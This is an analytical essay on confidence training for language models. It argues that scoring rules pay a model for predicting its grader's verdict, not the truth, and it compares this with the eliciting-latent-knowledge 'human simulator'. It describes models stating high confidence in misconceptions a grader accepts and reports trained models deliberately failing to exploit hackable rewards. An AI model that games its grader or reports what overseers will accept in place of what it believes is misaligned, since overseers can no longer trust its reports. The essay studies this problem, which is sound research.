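# When confidence training teaches a model to predict its grader: the parallel with eliciting latent knowledge

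## Background: stated confidence, graders and the problem of latent knowledge

Confidence training teaches a language model to state, with each answer, a probability that the answer is correct. A grader, which may be a person, another model, an answer key or a test program, then gives a verdict of 1 to accept the answer or 0 to reject it. The closer the model's stated probability is to the verdict, the more reward it earns.

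In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in this way. One of their examples asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in the film *Fugitive in Trieste*. The researchers had removed every paragraph that would settle the question from the accompanying text, leaving eight about films and a television episode in which Sernas appeared. The model reasoned that he had worked in French and Italian productions, answered "French", noted that the text didn't give his nationality, and stated a confidence of 0.4. The answer key has "Lithuanian-born French". The grader was a program that accepts only an exact match with the key, so it scored "French" as 0.

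The reward in this scheme has two parts, one for an accepted answer and one that grows as the stated confidence gets closer to the grader's verdict. The grader rejected "French", so the answer gets no reward on the first part. On the second, the stated confidence of 0.4 scores higher than 0.9 would have, but lower than 0.1. Yet it is far from clear that "French" is wrong, since Sernas was French by the answer key's own wording and most people who asked the question would accept the answer. The confidence that maximizes reward with this grader is therefore near zero, though a higher one would be more useful to a curious reader. The prompt even included a warning that an exact-match check would follow.

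### Why anyone wants a stated confidence

The usual reward for training models to reason is simpler. It gives one point if the answer matches the key and nothing otherwise, so a lucky guess scores the same as a known answer, and admitting ignorance scores no better than being wrong. Damani and colleagues argue that this reward encourages confident guessing, and they give an example. When asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (it was Annick Bricaud), the model trained with the simple reward named Laurence C. Smith and stated a confidence of 100 out of 100. The same model before any such training named Lisa Levin, with a confidence of 0.95. The version with confidence training also got it wrong, naming a third person, but its stated confidence was 0.25, the only one of the three that would alert a user who couldn't check the answer.

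In medicine or law, a warning that an answer may be wrong can matter as much as the answer. Stated confidence also lets a system pass on an answer when the confidence clears some threshold, and otherwise abstain or call in a person. Researchers can sometimes read a model's uncertainty from its internal states, but ordinary users cannot. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence is these users' main source of information about how unsure a model is. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the more ambitious goal of honest AI systems. They assumed that a system cannot be honest unless it can judge how far to trust its own knowledge and report that judgement faithfully.

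### Calibration

A model's stated confidence is useful only if it is related to how often the model is right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. To measure it, researchers group answers given with about the same confidence and calculate the share that are correct. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, by asking each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. By their definition, a well-calibrated model correctly answers half of the questions on which it states 50% confidence.

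Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and states 80% each time.

| Answers marked right, out of 100 | What the stated 80% amounts to |
|---|---|
| 80 | Calibrated |
| 60 | Overconfident by 20 points |
| 95 | Underconfident by 15 points |

A model can be well calibrated and still give very poor answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, which has zero calibration error. A model that is always right but always states 0% has the largest possible calibration error. Calibrated confidence also may not help a user choose between answers. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those numbers which answers to distrust.

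The table does not show who graded the answers, and that omission is what matters most for this subject. Its rows could describe three models under one grader, or one model's single set of answers under three graders: a careful fact-checker, a string match that rejects paraphrases, and a lenient judge. Calibration is always measured against some grader's verdicts. Kadavath and colleagues came close to saying this when they explained that their models were being asked whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)".

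### Why open answers need a grader

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark because a program only has to compare two letters, though the key may still be wrong. When a model answers in its own words, the same answer can take many forms. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a key that reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a model that answers "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". A program that compares strings would treat these as different answers, so a grader has to judge whether they are equivalent, and that judgement can be wrong.

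Researchers therefore choose a grader to suit the material. Damani and colleagues used three: exact string match for one set of trivia questions, a program that checks mathematical expressions, and, for several other tests, a language model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) that received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and output yes or no. In mathematics they trained only on problems with numerical answers, because errors by the checker can destabilise training. Other groups use graders in sequence. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first checks for an exact match and accepts any answer that has one. If there is no match, a model judge, gpt-5.6-luna, checks whether the answer is correct but phrased differently.

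These precautions exist because the simple graders are often wrong, mostly by rejecting correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had human annotators check 141 short answers that exact match had already marked. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 answers that the annotators found correct, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, cut the wrongful rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

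A model judge does better, but the improvement is limited if it sees only the reference list, because it then tends to mark down correct answers that the list omits. In another batch, Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to the annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that also received facts from Wikipedia gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

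Longer lists and better-informed judges can fix much of this, but they cannot as easily fix cases where the grader has no way of telling whether the answer is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to label pieces of code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's labels. The engineer labels ordinary code reliably, but labels code "correct" when its fault is too subtle for them to find. A more capable model may detect the fault, which raises the question of whether it should give the true label or the one the engineer would give. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, had posed that question in a general form some years before.

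### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem of training a system to report what it knows about matters that its trainers cannot check. The problem is now known by the report's title or its initials, ELK. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. Friedl and colleagues add that knowledge can be hidden even from someone who has all the data. For example, a drone may send its operator the full feed from its laser range-finder, but an operator who cannot read the raw points cannot tell how far away the wall is, even though the software that steers the drone may have an accurate estimate.

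The report uses a toy example in which a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. The vault has far too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate in the right combination, so the owner builds an AI system to do it. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure looks for the action sequence whose predicted video gets the best rating. The vault then carries out that sequence.

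With a powerful enough search, this should produce videos in which the diamond sits safely on its pedestal. The system can produce such a video by keeping the diamond safe, but also by letting the diamond go and putting a convincing fake in its place, or by tampering with the camera. The rating is the same in each case, because the raters see only the video and the actions are too complicated for them to follow. Christiano and colleagues do not object to installing more cameras, but they do not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may get round any given set of sensors. They also find the arrangement unstable, since the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

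*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, its computation must have taken the tampering into account. In this sense the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, and the report keeps the quotation marks. The report also limits the problem to clear cases. The model must understand the question, which must be about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and its answer must be plainly wrong. There must also be good reason to think the model knows the answer is wrong, most likely because it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

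The developers add a second output, which the report calls the reporter, to the predictor. It uses the predictor's internal computation to answer plain-language questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People have to supply the training answers, and their labels would be wrong in situations that fool them. The developers therefore let a weak AI operate the vault, because its attempts at tampering are obvious to anybody, and collect human answers about what happened. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly on these easy cases will also answer correctly on the hard ones.

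### Two reporters that pass the same test

Whether the hope is justified depends on what the reporter has learned to do. Christiano and colleagues describe two candidates. To define them precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the human each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, which can be used to calculate how likely unobserved things are given the observed ones. The two networks can have different variables. The predictor's might record what is at each point in space, while the human's has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".

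The direct translator answers from the model's own knowledge. It takes what the predictor has computed about each point in space, finds the point where the diamond is, and converts this into the human's terms. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the translator reports that.

The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has inferred. It takes only what a human would have seen (the video and the list of actions), simulates the inferences a human would draw, and reports the conclusion.

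Three situations show where the two agree and where they differ. The last two columns give their answers when asked whether the diamond is still in the room.

| What happens | What a human concludes from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robber fails and the diamond stays | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The robber carries it off in plain view | It is gone | No | No |
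| The robber leaves a convincing fake | It is there | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answer wherever the human is right. The easy training cases all fall under the first two rows, so both reporters get full marks on them, and no score computed from those cases can distinguish the two. They differ in the third row, which is the case the developers wanted a reporter for. If the reporter is a human simulator, the search procedure is again pushed toward plans that fool the camera, because the reporter will give the same wrong answer as a fooled human.

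The table assumes that the predictor is right about the facts. If the fake deceives the predictor too, the direct translator also answers "yes", which is wrong. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it reports what the system itself takes to be most probable. ELK aims only for honesty, since no training method can make a system report what it does not know.

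The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" because a trained system can learn to imitate whatever grades it, whether a person or a program. The problem therefore extends to the graders used in confidence training, including the string match that rejected "French". The 2021 report mostly set aside mistakes in the training answers, but graders of open answers make such mistakes routinely.

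This report examines the claim that confidence training rewards a model most for stating the chance that its grader will accept the answer, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true. If the claim is right, a model that learns its grader's habits will come to resemble the human simulator. Its stated confidence will predict the grader's verdict, even when the model's latent knowledge indicates that the verdict will be wrong.

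## What a confidence reward pays for when a grader decides

Whether the claim holds depends on who supplies the verdict in each training method and how the reward combines that verdict with the model's stated confidence. The model states a confidence c, and the grader returns a verdict v, which is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The truth probability p is the probability that the answer is true, given what the model knows. The verdict probability q is the probability that the grader will accept the answer, also given what the model knows. Developers can observe c and v, so they can compute a reward from them. They cannot observe p or q, and the truth affects training only through the grader.

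### Supervised training on graded answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. Most of the questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. The model answered each question 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and a program compared each answer with the reference strings. If 20 answers matched, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

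The model then learned to predict these labels. Its loss was −log c for each "I know" and −log(1 − c) for each "I don't know", so over the 30 copies the loss is lowest at c = 20/30, the share of answers that the string comparison accepted. Kadavath and colleagues put ten solved examples before every question, mainly to keep the answers in the format that the string comparison requires. This removes one reason for rejecting correct answers, but the label still records only whether the strings matched.

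A later method estimates confidence in a particular answer instead of the question as a whole. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) gathered about 20,000 examples from 16 benchmarks, marked the model's answers right or wrong, and trained a classifier to output the probability that an answer is correct. One version of the classifier is a small network that takes the model's last layer as input and leaves the model unchanged. Two other versions also adjust the model itself. When the model answers in its own words, a strong auxiliary language model acts as the grader and decides whether the answer matches the reference. The researchers checked this grader against human marking and judged it a cheap and effective substitute.

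They also set aside 2,000 examples for temperature scaling, a final adjustment that sharpens or flattens all the predicted probabilities until they fit the grader's marks. This can correct a mismatch between the classifier and the grader, but not one between the grader and the truth, because it uses the same kind of marks as the training.

### Rewards for a stated probability

In reinforcement learning the model writes its confidence as text, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned high rewards. The reward that Damani and colleagues used, with its two parts, is

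reward = v − (c − v)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. At a confidence of 0.9, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.99 and a rejected answer gets −0.81. At a confidence of 0.1, the rejected answer would have gotten only −0.01.

The method worked well by its own measure. On HotpotQA, the question set behind the Jacques Sernas example, the calibration error was 0.37 after training with the simple reward and 0.03 after confidence training, while accuracy hardly differed (63.0% and 62.1%). Both training and testing used exact match to grade answers, so the 0.03 error measures how well the model's confidence agrees with exact match.

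Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward instead:

reward = log c if v = 1, and log(1 − c) if v = 0

The model states a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability c. The program keeps c slightly away from 0 and 1 because the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

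The grader for TriviaQA was a program that scored an answer by its word overlap with each reference answer. The score combines the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and the program accepts the answer if the score is above 0.5. Errors are easy to construct. If the reference is "World War II" and the model answers "World War I", two of the three words match, so the score is about 0.67 and the program accepts a wrong answer. A correct answer that shares no words with any reference scores zero.

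Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe their target as the likelihood of being correct given the model's internal knowledge, which is p. But their formal condition for perfect calibration uses the judging function's output, which makes the target q. The two are equal if the judging function never errs. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a language model as the judge, or a reward model trained on human preferences. The target would then be the approval of that judge, or of the people whose preferences the reward model learned.

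### A listener or a reader in between

Two methods from 2024 place a simulated person between the model and the answer key. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) aims to calibrate tone and detail as well as explicit numbers, since an authoritative manner can convince people as much as a percentage does. A second language model plays a listener who accepts or rejects each response. It is told to ignore its own knowledge and sees the response with the answer blanked out, so it has to judge by the phrasing.

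The listener's decision therefore takes the place of the stated confidence, and the verdict comes from the TriviaQA key: an answer is right if it exactly matches one of the listed forms. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes like this:

(right, accepted) = (wrong, rejected) > (right, rejected) > (wrong, accepted)

Training takes pairs of responses to the same question and makes the higher-ranked one more likely relative to the other. The ranking assigns no numerical rewards, but it implies a threshold for when to sound convincing. Suppose a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects are each worth 1, a wrong answer that the listener accepts is worth 0, and a right answer that the listener rejects is worth m, between 0 and 1. If q is the chance that the answer matches the key, a convincing response is worth q on average and an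 unconvincing one is worth (1 − q) + mq. Sounding convincing is better only when q is greater than 1/(2 − m), which is always above one half. The rule is cautious, as its designers intended, but the caution applies to the chance of matching the key.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, worked with whole paragraphs, which may contain many claims of varying certainty. They had in mind readers such as a doctor who studies a case note and later has to choose a treatment. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, a simulated reader uses it to spread probability over possible answers to a related question, and the reward is

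reward = log r(y)

where y is the answer in the key and r(y) is the probability that the reader gives to it. Two smaller terms keep the reader's probabilities close to a total of 1 and the model close to its starting point. The key again comes from TriviaQA. If it contains an outdated answer, and the model can anticipate this, the best-paid paragraph leads the reader to the outdated answer. The reader affects how the model has to express its uncertainty, while the key still determines what the uncertainty is about.

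### Why the reward is highest at the verdict probability

For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. The grader accepts the answer with probability q, in which case the squared error is (1 − c)², and rejects it with probability 1 − q, in which case the error is c². The expected error is therefore

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²
= c² − 2qc + q
= (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's choice of c affects only the first term, which is zero when c = q and positive otherwise. The other part of the reward that Damani and colleagues used is v, which does not depend on c, so for any given answer the full reward is also highest at c = q. A model that states p instead receives (q − p)² less reward on average.

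A reward of this kind is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the forecaster states its real probability of the scored event, in this case acceptance by the grader. Damani and colleagues prove their version for "an arbitrary binary correctness signal", so it holds equally for exact match, a lenient judge and a coin toss. Because the theorem covers any such signal, it can't guarantee that the stated probability is the probability that the answer is true.

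The logarithmic reward has the same peak. Its expected value is q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c), and the slope of this expression, q/c − (1 − q)/(1 − c), is zero only at c = q. The cost of stating p is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which, unlike the Brier cost, has no upper limit unless the program restricts the range of c.

A more sophisticated reward formula does not solve this problem, as a general result in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper considers any smooth functions f(c) and g(c) that give the rewards for accepted and rejected answers. If the pair is a proper scoring rule, then f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every c, where primes denote slopes. Call their common value h(c). The slope of the expected reward is then (c − q)h(c), where q is the probability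 that the answer is accepted. When h is negative, as it is for the Brier and logarithmic rewards, the expected reward rises until c reaches q and then falls.

Tan and colleagues used this freedom to design some rewards that penalize overstating confidence less than understating it, and others that do the reverse. Their trained models mostly showed the corresponding bias. These designs change how steeply the reward falls on either side of q, but they don't move its peak.

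Tan and colleagues define a reward function as such a pair combined with an evaluator that decides whether the answer is correct. They list evaluator errors as a limitation of their work, since these may affect the model's confidence. They also write that a strictly proper reward makes honesty about uncertainty the only optimal policy, provided that each question has a determinate answer and the evaluator is deterministic. That condition seems too weak, because exact match is deterministic and would still reject "French" every time.

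Once the model has answered, a fixed key and a fixed program determine the verdict, so the objective chance of acceptance is either 0 or 1. This makes it puzzling what a q between the two could mean. Damani and colleagues note this and reply that a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain. In hindsight the best confidence for "French" was zero, but the model could not see the key. In training it could learn how often answers of that sort pass.

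The model's stated confidence of 0.4 could reflect different beliefs. The model might have thought there was a 40% chance that Sernas was French and expected the grading program to make no mistakes. Or it might have thought the chance was 60% and expected the program to reject one in three correct answers because of their wording. A person asking about Sernas would want to hear 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, but the model would state 0.4 in both.

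A consistency test in the same work is similarly ambiguous. Damani and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in different answers to one question adds up to at most 1, as it should if only one can be correct. On HotpotQA, the sums cluster closely around 1. But exact match with a single key can accept only one wording, so the probabilities that it accepts "French" and "Lithuanian-born French" cannot add up to more than 1, although both answers may be true. Sums near 1 are therefore expected both from a model that predicts the grading program and from one that reports its knowledge about answers that exclude each other.

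### From the truth probability to the verdict probability

How far q lies from p depends on two error rates. Let a be the chance that the grader accepts the answer if it is wrong, and b the chance that the grader rejects it if it is right. The grader can accept the answer in two ways: the answer is right and the grader recognizes this, with probability (1 − b)p, or the answer is wrong and gets through, with probability a(1 − p). Adding the two gives

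q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

or, with the terms rearranged,

q = a + (1 − a − b)p

The second form shows how strongly the confidence that maximizes expected reward depends on the model's knowledge. With a perfect grader, a and b are both zero and q = p. As the errors grow, the coefficient of p shrinks.

If a grader has the same error rates on every answer, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, then q = 0.7p + 0.1.

| Truth probability p | Best-paid confidence q | Average cost of stating p |
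|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.040 |

The stated confidence that maximizes expected reward, q, ranges from 0.1 when the truth probability p is 0 to 0.8 when p is 1. This distortion is fairly harmless. Because q rises with p, the model's confidence still sorts its answers in the right order, and anyone who knows the grader's two error rates can recover the truth probability as p = (q − 0.1)/0.7. The incentive to state q instead of p is also weak, since stating p lowers the expected reward by at most 0.04.

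Matters are different when the error belongs to a particular answer. Suppose the question is which human-made structure an astronaut on the Moon can see with the naked eye. Many people would answer "the Great Wall of China", and a grader who shares this belief will accept it. A well-informed model knows that it is false. Let p = 0.02, a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. Then

q = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.95

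The model gets the highest expected reward by stating 95% confidence in an answer to which it assigns a 2% chance of being true. Honestly stating 2% would reduce its expected reward by (0.95 − 0.02)², or about 0.86, which is more than twenty times the largest reduction in the table.

The correct answer to the same question, "none", suffers the opposite fate. It is unfamiliar to this grader, who takes it for an evasion or a mistake. Let p = 0.97, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Then

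q = 0.1 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.10

The best-paid confidence in a nearly certain truth is 10%, and stating 97% costs about 0.76.

In both Moon examples a and b add up to 1, so the factor in front of p is zero. The grader responds to how familiar the answer is, regardless of whether it is true. For the Great Wall answer, a confidence of 0.95 would maximize expected reward whatever the model knew, and no formula could recover p from that number. If a and b add up to more than 1, the confidence that maximizes expected reward falls as the model becomes more certain that its answer is true.

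A calibration test with the same grader would not reveal this. If the model gave 100 popular misconceptions of this kind and stated 95% confidence in each, the grader would accept about 95 of them, and the model would count as calibrated. If it had stated 2% each time, it would have counted as underconfident by 93 points.

### Errors that the model can predict

The rates a and b in the formula are the model's estimates for the particular answer being graded, so a grader's overall error rate does not determine how much damage it does. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions with certainty, but the answer key is wrong for 100 of them, so the grader rejects the model's correct answers to those 100.

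If nothing in the questions indicates which keys are wrong, the model faces the same 10% risk of rejection on every item, so it does best by stating a confidence of 0.9 throughout. If instead all the wrong keys belong to one recognizable group, such as dates copied from an unreliable almanac, the model can learn to state 0 for that group and 1 for the rest.

| Where the wrong keys are | Best-paid confidence | Average squared error at that confidence | Average squared error if the model states 1 throughout |
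|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0.9 on every question | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| In one recognizable group | 0 on the group, 1 elsewhere | 0 | 0.10 |

The grader makes 100 mistakes in both cases. When the mistakes are scattered, a model that always states p earns 0.01 less reward per question than it could. When they follow a pattern, it earns 0.10 less, and the response that earns the most reward is to deny outright 100 claims the model has learned are true.

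Random grader errors are mistakes that the model cannot predict from the question and the answer. They shift or compress the whole scale, as in the case with constant rates. Systematic grader errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. They change q by different amounts for different items, so they can reverse the order of two answers.

The line between them depends partly on the model. A mistake in the key that looks arbitrary to a small model may be predictable to one that was trained on the almanac. The simple graders also make predictable errors. A model trained against exact match could learn to lower its confidence whenever a correct answer has several natural wordings. Against the word-overlap rule, it could learn that a long name that differs from the key in a single word will probably be marked correct. The reward favours learning these patterns, but whether a given model does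 so is an empirical question.

### Training the answer together with the confidence

In the methods discussed so far, the answer is fixed and training can change only the confidence. The two supervised methods work this way, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues deliberately designed their reinforcement learning method to do the same. Their model first generates an answer, which training then treats as part of the input, and only the confidence is rewarded. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training. A bad grader can distort the confidence in this setup, but it gives the model no direct reason to change its answers.

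Damani and colleagues train both together, as do Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, whose pairs may contain different answers, and Band and colleagues, whose reward depends on the whole paragraph. For the Brier reward the consequence is easy to calculate. The expected value of v is q, and the expected squared error is the expression derived above, so the expected reward is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)²

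At the best confidence, c = q, the expected reward is q². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer the grader is most likely to mark correct and stating that probability as its confidence. Damani and colleagues prove this for calibrated predictions in the second half of their theorem and call it a correctness incentive.

That is the answer most likely to be true if the grader is accurate, or if it errs at constant rates that add up to less than 1, since the order by q is then the same as the order by p. Systematic errors can make the two orders differ. Suppose one model considers both answers to the Moon question and gives 97% to "none" and 2% to the Great Wall. If the grader marks each answer separately, the expected rewards are as follows.

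| Answer | Model states p | Model states q |
|---|---|---|
| "None" (p = 0.97, q = 0.10) | −0.75 | 0.01 |
| "The Great Wall of China" (p = 0.02, q = 0.95) | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The true answer with an honest confidence earns the least of the four combinations, and the misconception with a confidence of 95% earns the most. Honest confidence alone would not make the true answer the better choice. The left-hand column shows that even a model that always stated p would earn more by naming the Great Wall and adding that this is almost certainly false.

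Even without confidence training, the simple reward, which counts only acceptance, favors the misconception. Its expected value is 0.95 for the Great Wall and 0.10 for "none". But that reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model might still, by luck, have given a low number that warned the user. The combined reward is higher in expectation when the model also states high confidence in the misconception.

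Joint training can also distort answers when the grader makes no mistakes, if the two parts of the reward are weighted wrongly. Tan and colleagues call a reward hackable if a model can sometimes get a higher reward by failing on purpose. The clearest case is the Brier score alone, without the reward for an accepted answer. If the grader accepts an answer with probability q, the expected score at the best stated confidence is −q(1 − q), which is highest, at zero, when either acceptance or rejection is certain. An answer that is sure to fail, with a stated confidence of 0, therefore scores as well as one that is sure to pass, and it is much easier to find.

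Doubling the weight of the Brier term in the combined reward changes the expected reward at the best confidence to q(2q − 1), where q is the chance that the grader accepts the answer. This is negative whenever q is below one half, so if the model's best answer falls below that threshold, it does better to give nonsense and state a confidence of 0. With a logarithmic term of weight 1 in place of the Brier term, the threshold is higher, at about 0.65. Damani and colleagues had already proved that the plain logarithmic score cannot guarantee the correctness incentive, because its penalties are unbounded and no fixed reward for an accepted answer can always outweigh them.

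Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One of their question sets was a version of HotpotQA with two source texts removed at random, so that some questions were much harder than others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| v (no reward for confidence) | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| v − (c − v)² | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
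| v − 2(c − v)² | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| v plus the logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| −(c − v)² (Brier score alone) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the doubled Brier term, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, where it can get a higher reward by failing on purpose. Some models gave up on questions and replied with phrases such as "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. The reward that Damani and colleagues proposed (second row) did not cause this damage.

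The results on the other question sets were mixed. The doubled Brier term almost completely destroyed accuracy on one collection of mathematics problems, but made hardly any difference on another, or on the version of HotpotQA that includes all the relevant sources. Tan and colleagues leave open when the problem arises. An incentive in the expected reward evidently does not always change a model's behaviour, at least in small models and training runs of this length. The same caution applies to the Moon example, which only calculates which policy has the highest expected reward. The experiment does show, however, that a model can learn to choose answers because it can predict the grader's verdict on them, even when that verdict is a rejection.

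Non-hackable rewards remove the motive to fail on purpose, and Tan and colleagues describe them as an incentive to answer as well as possible. But the grader again decides what counts as answering well. Under such a reward, a question is hard if even the best answer has a low q, which can happen when the model knows the answer perfectly well. Suppose the grader of the Moon question is likely to reject every answer the model can think of, and "none" has the best chance at q = 0.10. With the doubled Brier term, the expected reward for "none" is −0.08. Nonsense gets 0, so the model does better to withhold an answer it is 97% sure is true. With the non-hackable version, the expected reward for "none" is 0.01, just enough to make it worth saying, with a stated confidence of 10%. If the model can also think of the Great Wall, the expected reward for that answer is 0.90.

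## The two kinds of reporter, and how far the parallel holds

The two set-ups correspond part by part. A model that names the Great Wall and states 95% confidence reports the grader's own conclusion, much as the human simulator reports what the SmartVault's owner would conclude.

| In the SmartVault | In confidence training |
|---|---|
| The predictor, which works out what happens in the vault | The model that answers the question |
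| The reporter, an added output that answers the owner's questions | The stated confidence |
| The person who labels the reporter's training cases | The grader |
| The video and the list of actions, which are all this person sees | The question and the answer, plus a key if the grader has one |
| "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" | "Is this answer correct?" |
| A theft hidden behind a convincing fake | A wrong answer that the grader accepts |
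| Human simulator | Grader simulator, which states the verdict probability q |
| Direct translator | Direct translator, which states the truth probability p |

The vault's reporter answers yes or no, whereas a confidence is a number. An appendix to the ELK report narrows this difference with an example in which both reporters state probabilities. Christiano and colleagues set it in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The predictor assigns probabilities to complete, cell-by-cell histories of the grid. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain the changing counts by a few kinds of object, such as one that has five cells and moves diagonally. They ask the reporter for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time.

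The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the predictor's probabilities for every history in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator works out which counts people would see, reasons from them as a person would, and states the resulting probability.

Unlike a human simulator, a grader simulator predicts a verdict rather than a degree of belief. Suppose a grader is 60% sure that an answer is right, and accepts any answer that seems more likely right than wrong. A human simulator would state 0.6. But a model that can predict the grader's reasoning does best to state 1, because the grader will accept the answer. The training signal doesn't include the grader's doubts, so a grader simulator can be more confident than the grader it imitates.

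### Who knows more about the answer

The gap between p and q depends on the information the model and the grader each have about the answer, and on how well each reasons from it. Friedl and colleagues illustrate a difference in information with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they could not see it until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. A reliable answer key gives a grader a similar advantage over a model that has to infer the answer.

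With such a key, predicting the verdict is nearly the same task as predicting the truth. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who must rule on offside using reports from linesmen who are right 99% of the time. An infallible video review later checks every decision, and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee cannot consult the review beforehand, so the best policy is to announce whatever seems most likely, which is honest even when the call turns out to be wrong.

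A model in training faces the same situation when the key is good. If it gives its answer a 60% chance of being true, and the grader errs once in a hundred times in either direction, then q is 0.598. The model's best basis for predicting the verdict is its own knowledge of the subject. However, the grader must also recognize a right answer. An exact-match grader had the answer key for the Sernas question and still rejected "French".

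If the model and the grader have read the same sources and draw the same conclusions, p and q are nearly equal when both are nearly certain. When both are in doubt, q depends on how the grader turns doubt into a verdict. If both give an answer a 70% chance of being correct, a grader who accepts any answer that is more likely than not to be correct will always accept it, so q is 1. If the verdict instead comes from a random member of a group who weigh the same evidence differently, perhaps 70% of them would accept it, in which case q equals p. Even with the first kind of grader, where the grader simulator's probabilities are more extreme than the direct translator's, p and q differ by less than one half and lie on the same side of one half, so both reporters favour the same answers.

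No such limit applies when the model knows more than the grader, and the gap can approach 1, as it did for the Great Wall. That example needed a poorly informed grader, but in current research mathematics even experts can have trouble judging whether an answer is right.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For some results, OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof.

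For the others, a mathematician has to read the argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, had already acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. Some readers of the October manuscripts did not reach a verdict. Infobae reports that a colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, could not understand the paper on a favourite problem.

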